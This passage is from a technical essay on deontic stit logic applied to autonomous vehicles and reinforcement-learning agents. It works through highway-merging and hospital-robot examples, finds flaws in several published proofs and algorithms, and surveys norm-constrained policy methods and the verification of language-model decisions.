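Step 3 is slightly stricter than Horty's test, because it discards an action only if another action's worst value is higher than its best. Suppose overtaking on a clear road is worth exactly 4, so that overtaking ranges from 1 to 4 and hanging back from 4 to 6. By Horty's definition hanging back dominates, since it can't turn out worse and may turn out better. But the algorithm doesn't discard overtaking, because the two values tie, and so it misses the duty to stay in lane. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* correctly states in its appendix that one action does at least as well as another if its worst value is at least the other's best, but the proof there doesn't account for the algorithm's stricter test. The remedy is to discard an action in a tie too, unless all the values of both actions are equal.

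A more serious difference is that the algorithm never divides the histories into states according to what the other agents do. In the two-drug example, the old drug's values (1 to 4) overlap with the new drug's (2 to 5), so the algorithm would keep both, although the dominance ought requires the new one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the method also works for several agents once their automata are combined, but it still compares ranges that each cover everything the other agents might do.

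Both differences cause the program to keep too many actions. It never discards an optimal one, so any unconditional duty it reports is real, but it may miss others. A permission is the absence of a contrary duty, so each duty the program misses can lead it to report a permission that the car doesn't have, which is the worse kind of mistake for a safety check.

### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a controller from the engineering literature that lets a car join a highway, cruise and leave. If every car has this controller, there are no collisions. Their automaton allows for cars without it, so the car can end up in a collision from any state except the one in which it has given up joining.

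They first check three ordinary temporal formulas about the car's mission, all of which are true: the car can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit within four steps, and at least one future has no collision. They then check duties and permissions, and repeat this on a modified automaton. There, the car can yield or not when it joins, and a collision happens only if it fails to yield and another car, β, drives aggressively. In the table, X means "at the next moment", F≤4 means "within four steps", and d again means that α does not proceed before it has right of way.

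| Formula | Original automaton | Modified automaton |
|---|---|---|
| ⊙[α cstit: G¬collision] | false unless α has given up joining | false at the start, true where no path leads to a collision |
| ⊙[α cstit: X¬collision] | false unless α has given up joining | true at the point of joining |
| P[α cstit: F≤4 exit] | true at the start | early exit no longer always permitted |
| P[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: d]] | true at the point of joining, but trivially | false there |
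| P[α cstit: [α dstit: ¬d]] | false at the point of joining | false there |

The car in the original automaton has no duty to avoid collisions because it cannot avoid them alone. Even the conditional duty to ensure that there is never a collision, *given* that there is never a collision, is false, because each of the car's actions still includes a history with a collision. (Strictly, the algorithm covers only conditions that a fixed number of steps can decide, and this isn't one.)

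The modified car gains a duty not to collide in the next moment because its designers gave yielding a high weight and added the assumption that β won't hit a car that yields. Without that assumption, no weights could have created the duty.

The permission to leave within four steps is for an ambulance that may need to leave early. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain permission as being able to ensure something without violating a duty, but their definition is weaker and only requires an optimal action that leaves the result possible. By the same definition, Horty's gambler is permitted to see to it that she wins, although she can't ensure it. The formula ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] would express the permission they describe, since it is true only if some optimal action guarantees A. In the modified automaton, even this weak permission can fail. When polite cruising is the only optimal action, the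 car has to spend at least a moment on the highway before leaving, which may be too long for the ambulance.

The last two rows concern assertive driving. In the original automaton, α always waits for right of way, so the permission not to insist on waiting is true whatever the weights are. The stronger permission, to ensure that it does *not* wait, is false because no action achieves this. In the modified automaton, the designers can make both permissions true by changing the weights so that not yielding is also optimal, but the car then loses its duty not to collide at the next moment. A designer who wanted a more assertive car might easily overlook this side effect, and detecting it is probably the program's most useful result here.

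The program is written in Python and passes the temporal checks to an existing model checker, nuXmv. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas publish the code but report no running times, so the case study doesn't show how long the method would take for a junction full of cars.

### Having, meeting and imposing a duty

A positive result from the program means that the values in the automaton imply the duty, not that the car will fulfil it. In the example with the truck, the car has a duty never to tailgate, but tailgating is still one of its actions, and the check doesn't stop the controller from choosing it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* therefore divides the work between a system designer, who makes sure that the car has the right duties, and a control engineer, who then builds a controller that meets them.

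Showing that a controller meets its duties requires a proof about its behaviour. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following the RSS rules for driving forwards and braking don't collide. The proof carries over to Python code derived from the model, and monitors then compare the model with a simulation. This approach needs no values and no operator for "ought". It can show that a car never hits the one ahead, but not whether avoiding the collision was the car's duty or what the car ought to do after breaking a rule.

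The formula ⊙[α cstit: ¬c] is true or false of an automaton that already exists, so writing it in a specification does not give a car the duty it expresses. If the formula is false, somebody has to change the weights, the available actions or the assumptions about other drivers to make it true. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made their changes by hand and leave automatic adjustment of the weights for later work. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) build their model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and then query it in temporal logic.

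Deriving duties from values lets the duties change with the situation, which is an advantage, but bad values produce bad duties. If the designers of the highway car had made not yielding the *only* optimal action, the program would have correctly reported that the car ought not to yield.

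## Obligations of robots that learn from rewards

The designers of the highway car chose the weights behind its duties by hand. A robot trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so one can ask what it ought to do by the standard of that reward. To answer this question, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced expected act utilitarianism (EAU) in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022). EAU is a variant of dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) that ranks actions by expected value.

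### A delivery robot with four states

The usual model for such a robot is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine down a corridor. It can go carefully or rush.

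| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | careful | halfway |
| Start | rush | bedside (0.95) or collision (0.05) |
| Halfway | careful | bedside |
| Halfway | rush | bedside (0.95) or collision (0.05) |

The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the bedside and −5 for a collision. The other two states give no reward. The run ends when the robot reaches the bedside or collides.

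A *policy* assigns one action to each state. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted reward,

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]

where R(sₜ) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9. Going carefully all the way is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Rushing from the start is worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5) = 8.325. Going carefully to the halfway point and then rushing is worth only 0.9 × 8.325, or about 7.49. The best policy is therefore to rush from the start, and to go carefully from the halfway point if the robot is ever there. A policy that does at least as well as any other from every state is called *Bellman-optimal*.

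### From the process to a stit tree

To evaluate stit formulas, one unrolls the process into a tree. The start becomes the first moment, each possible next state becomes a later moment, and each complete run becomes a history. The value of a history is its discounted reward.

| History | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | The robot rushes and reaches the bedside | 9 |
| h₂ | The robot rushes and collides | −4.5 |
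| h₃ | It goes carefully all the way | 8.1 |
| h₄ | It goes carefully, then rushes, and reaches the bedside | 8.1 |
| h₅ | It goes carefully, then rushes, and collides | −4.05 |

At the first moment, the robot's choice cells are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄, h₅}. If the robot could turn back from the halfway point, each return to the start would add a new moment to the tree. "Rush" would then name many different cells, so *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) suggests translating decision processes into Horty and Pacuit's models with action types.

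Neither cell dominates the other, so under DAU both actions are optimal and the robot has no duty to rush or to go carefully. EAU compares averages instead. The quality of an action K at a moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

The sum covers the moments m′ that K may lead to, and the maximum covers the actions K′ available there. When no further choice remains, Q(K) is the sum of each history's value times its probability. Going carefully has a quality of 8.1, because the best continuation is to go on carefully. Rushing has a quality of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−4.5) = 8.325.

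These numbers match those from the decision process, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that the match is general. If each history's value is the sum of its discounted rewards, the optimal actions in the tree are the Bellman-optimal ones. Their definition needs some care when chance events continue forever, because each infinite history then has probability zero and the sum over histories is zero. Bellman's equation, which works backwards from one state to the next, avoids this problem.

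Like the belief-based ought, EAU yields many duties that dominance does not. McNamara's driver, for example, had no duty under dominance to keep the appointment. If one driver in a thousand runs the red light, driving is worth 9.99 on average and staying at home 4.999, so under EAU the driver ought to drive.

### Reading off an obligation

The expected ought, ⊗[α cstit: A], is true if every action of the highest quality guarantees A. When outcomes depend on chance, an action can seldom guarantee a result, but it can guarantee that the result has a certain probability. EAU therefore expresses obligations in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which P≥0.9(F b) means that b will eventually happen with probability at least 0.9.

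In the corridor, rushing is the only optimal action, and it leads to the bedside at the next moment with probability 0.95. So ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.95(X bedside)] is true, but it would be false with 0.96 in place of 0.95.

The 2022 definition fixes only the robot's first action and requires the formula to hold whatever the robot does later. If the penalty for a collision is 20, rushing from the start is now worth 7.65, so the robot ought to start carefully. But it has no duty to ensure that it never collides, because it could still rush from the halfway point. Later papers consider the whole optimal policy, using strategies as Horty does for Professor Procrastinate. Under this approach the robot does have that duty, because the optimal policy is careful throughout.

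Makarova and Abbas connect the two fields by saying that a learning agent has an obligation if following its optimal policy produces behaviour that satisfies the PCTL formula, and that it meets the obligation if it acts optimally. If several policies are optimal, all of them must satisfy the formula. As with the self-driving car, an agent can have an obligation without meeting it, because training may stop at a policy that isn't optimal.

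One of the laws that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list for EAU would erase this distinction. They write "ought implies can" as ⊗[α cstit: A] → [α cstit: A], which means the agent *does* see to whatever it ought to. The same assumption caused trouble for the hospital robots in intensive care. The proof of this law shows only that some available action guarantees A, so the formula should end in ◇[α cstit: A].

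Their program checks an obligation much as the one for cars does, but it finds the optimal actions by value iteration and uses PRISM, an existing model checker for probabilistic systems, to check the formula.

### When the reward is wrong

The corridor robot also ought to see to it that it has at least a one in twenty chance of hitting somebody. Rushing leads to a collision with probability 0.05, so ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.05(F collision)] is true. The robot has this duty because the collision penalty is 5. If the penalty were more than 10, it would have a duty to go carefully instead, and at exactly 10 the two actions tie and it has neither duty. Whoever set the penalty may not have thought about it, but EAU cannot classify the resulting duty as a mistake because the reward is the model's only standard of value.

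Shea-Blymyer and Abbas see this as a reason to compute the obligations, because a reward function has moral consequences that nobody wrote down, and a designer can read a list of obligations more easily than a table of numbers. In their example, the designer of a nurse robot expects it to have a duty to help a patient eventually, but is surprised that it also has a duty to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4.

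Surprising obligations are hard to find among the trivial ones. Even with a low limit on length, there can be more than 100,000 formulas. The researchers therefore built a tool that learns which obligations interest the designer. The designer scores some from 0 to 100, and the tool proposes others that the model checker has confirmed. Four graduate students tried it on a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They gave the tool's proposals an average score of 66. Random valid obligations, including one about what the agent does while standing inside a wall, averaged 13.

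This is a sensible way to debug a reward, but it changes what "ought" means, because ⊗ now expresses what the reward favours. A designer who reads about the collisions will conclude that the robot ought *not* to behave that way, and this second "ought" must be based on a standard other than the reward.

### Changing a policy to satisfy a norm

*Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) starts from a norm that people have chosen. A drone carries biohazardous material across a grid to a hospital. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in each of the other cells, so its best policy is to take the shortest route, which passes a children's playground. Because of wind, each move has a 70 per cent chance of going in the intended direction and a 10 per cent chance of going in each of the other three. The norm is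 that the drone ought to stay out of the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, since the wind might make certainty impossible.

They begin with the optimal policy and adjust the probabilities with which it selects each action. Two gradients show which small adjustments most increase the chance of satisfying the norm and which most increase the expected reward. They compare two ways of using these gradients:

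| Method | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward (at first 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the average of both gradients | almost 1 | below 110 |
| Follow the norm's gradient up to the threshold, then the reward's, and repeat | hovers around 0.75 | almost 120 |

Averaging gives up more reward than the norm requires, and in general doesn't guarantee that the policy reaches the threshold. Alternating gives up less reward, but a policy that hovers around 0.75 is sometimes below it, so one has to choose where to stop. Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the policy settled after roughly 300 of them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a running robot could adapt to a new norm in about 90 seconds.

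They also check a contrary-to-duty obligation by forcing the drone to make a move that breaks its first duty, then checking the second duty from the resulting state. This is Horty's method of repeating the calculation at a later moment.

The drone raises a puzzle about the logic, though. By the bridge result, an agent is obligated to satisfy a formula only if its optimal policy satisfies it. The drone's optimal policy fails the playground formula, which is why the policy needs changing. So under the model's reward, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, and it neglects the duties it does have by making the detour.

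### The best policy within a norm

Makarova and Abbas treat the task as a constrained maximisation, in which the robot must find the policy with the highest mission reward among all policies that satisfy the norm. They cover norms of the form "with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ is true", which include reaching a goal and reaching it without passing through a hazard. Their algorithm modifies policy improvement, a standard method of reinforcement learning.

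1. Begin with a policy that satisfies the norm. The policy with the highest chance of satisfying it will do if any will.
2. Visit the states in turn. At each one, work out the value of the current policy and the chance of satisfying the formula from every state.
3. Keep the actions that leave that chance at λ or above.
4. Of these, find the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if it improves on the current action.
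5. Stop when a full round of visits changes nothing.

The algorithm provably stops at a *local* optimum, meaning that changing the policy at any single state would either fail to improve it or break the norm. A policy that differs at two or more states may be better.

For example, suppose the robot goes through two corridors in a row, each like the earlier one, and the medicine is due at the end of the second. Suppose also that the norm requires at least a 0.94 probability that the robot reaches the bedside without a collision.

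| First corridor | Second corridor | Chance of no collision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 1 | 6.56 |
| rush | careful | 0.95 | 6.70 |
| careful | rush | 0.95 | 6.74 |
| rush | rush | 0.9025 | 6.89 |

The best policy within the norm is to rush only in the second corridor. But a robot that already rushes only in the first corridor is stuck, because slowing down there lowers its value and also rushing in the second breaks the norm.

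The example also shows an error in the proof. Step 3 tests an action by the chance of success *from the state where the robot takes it*, while the norm concerns the chance from the start. Suppose the algorithm begins with the careful policy. In the first corridor, rushing leaves a chance of 0.95, so the algorithm switches to rushing. In the second, rushing again leaves 0.95 from that point on, so it switches there too. The chance from the start is now 0.9025, which breaks the norm. On the next round, rushing in the first corridor no longer passes the test, but the algorithm stops at this forbidden policy because it switches only when the value rises, and going carefully would lower it. Checking the chance from the start before each switch would fix the error. The rest of the proof would then hold, since the value rises with every switch and the number of policies is finite.

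Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small processes and compared its results with the true optimum, which they found by trying every policy. The algorithm's final policies satisfied the norms.

| Process | Norm | Value of the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s₃ with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | found it |
| Four states | reach s₂ before s₃ with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | found it |
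| Robot on a grid of six states | reach s₂ with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | stopped at 26.03 |
| Robot on a grid of six states | reach a goal without a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | stopped at a local optimum |

In the third row the robot gets a third of the reward it could have had. The algorithm can avoid getting stuck like this by picking at random, in some fraction of cases, among the actions that pass step 3. For the norm in the last row, a fraction of 40 per cent worked best, and 42 of 100 runs then found the best policy. The algorithm stays stuck if it picks at random too rarely and doesn't settle if it does so too often. Each process took under 0.2 seconds, but the test had only six states.

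### A second reward behind the norm

Makarova and Abbas address the difficulty about rewards by separating two kinds. The designers write the *mission reward*, for instance for a home care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, as fast as possible. Norms govern how the robot does these tasks: breakfast usually follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas postulate an implicit *deontic reward* behind these norms, under which the policies that respect the norms are optimal. The deontic reward determines the robot's obligations, and the robot looks for the most mission reward among the policies with the highest deontic reward.

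This solves the puzzle about the drone, which has a duty to avoid the playground under the other reward, though not under the mission reward. A bad mission reward also does less damage, because it can no longer create the norm.

Makarova and Abbas acknowledge, however, that they don't have the deontic reward, and their algorithm never uses it. Somebody, perhaps a hospital or a regulator, has to supply the formula. Makarova and Abbas posit the deontic reward so that the formula can count as an obligation in a stit logic, and they add that their main theorem doesn't use the stit machinery.

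They suspect that no such reward exists for some norms, because others have proved this for linear temporal logic, a related language. The two-corridor example shows that this is also true for PCTL. The norm allows the robot to rush in either corridor but not in both. Suppose some reward for entering states made exactly the permitted policies optimal.

1. Rushing only in the first corridor would be optimal, so at the start, rushing would be a best action.
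2. Rushing only in the second would also be optimal, so at the entrance to the second corridor, rushing would be a best action too.
3. A policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal. So rushing in both corridors would be optimal, although the norm forbids it.

A reward that favoured only the careful policy would produce the obligation, but it would also rule out rushing once, which the norm allows. The two-level problem and the constrained problem are therefore not always the same.

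One can still assign values to whole histories, as Horty does, and lower the value of every history on which the robot rushes twice, but one must already know the norm to decide which values to lower. Makarova and Abbas notice this circularity and concede that it conflicts with Horty's basic premise that obligations derive from values. Van Berkel and Lyon's value-free models seem the more honest option here, because they directly mark some of an agent's choices as ideal.

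Norms can also be learned from examples. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that watches others shop in a simulated supermarket. If everyone it has seen in a given state does the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory. If they differ, it treats each observed action as permitted and all others as forbidden. It then learns to shop efficiently without trying forbidden actions. This shifts the burden of specifying norms from the people who write rules to the people who give demonstrations. Scheutz and Little admit that the learner may treat an action as obligatory when the shoppers chose it only because it was quickest.

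### Known models, labelled states and neural networks

EAU's methods require a finite model with known transition probabilities, but people often use reinforcement learning because they lack such a model. The model's size is less of an obstacle to checking obligations than to improving policies. Abbas and colleagues checked obligations in a 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole, with over 3 million transitions, and report times of 21 to 25 seconds per formula. The real cart moves continuously, so the reliability of the result depends on how well the finite model approximates that motion.

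The states also need labels. The drone can avoid the playground only because somebody has recorded which cells belong to it. A home care robot would need labels for facts such as whether a person is dressed or wants to be left alone.

As of December 2026, no published work seems to apply EAU, or any other stit logic of obligation, to a robot run by a large neural network or a language model. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the problem. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives obligations from the highest expected value in a logic of changing information, and applies this approach to puzzles rather than to trained agents.

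In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) train neural-network agents to play the arcade game Pac-Man under explicit norms. The norms are formulas that describe violations, and the agent loses points for each violation. A norm against eating ghosts reduced the number eaten per game from about 3.7 to fewer than 0.01, and the score from about 1,490 points to about 850. The agents also learned a contrary-to-duty obligation to sit out a turn after eating a ghost. The method does not require known transition probabilities, but it does need labelled states, which Neufeld and colleagues suggest an image recogniser could provide. It also gives no proof that the trained agent will comply.

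They also warn against giving a norm absolute priority. If a self-driving car must avoid collisions above all else, and any trip carries some risk, its best policy is never to drive. A threshold such as λ avoids this problem, provided someone can justify its value.

The closest work on language models is *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). Their tool describes each state of a known decision process to the language model in words, reads an action from its reply, and repeats this for every state the model's choices can lead to. A model checker then computes the exact probability of a failure. In a four-by-four grid representing a frozen lake, four of five small open models fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in,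 but its choices could lead to only four cells, too few to reach the goal. These models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same kind of logic to the text a language model generates.

Neither method has an operator for "ought". *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does use obligations, such as a duty to notify a security officer after certain actions, along with permissions and waivers, for agents driven by language models. But those agents are office software, and the rules come from the organisation that runs them. Gross and colleagues' check could show that a language model meets the PCTL content of a duty in a small, known environment, but not that the model has the duty in EAU's sense. Having the duty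 depends on a reward under which some policy is optimal, and their check doesn't use a reward.
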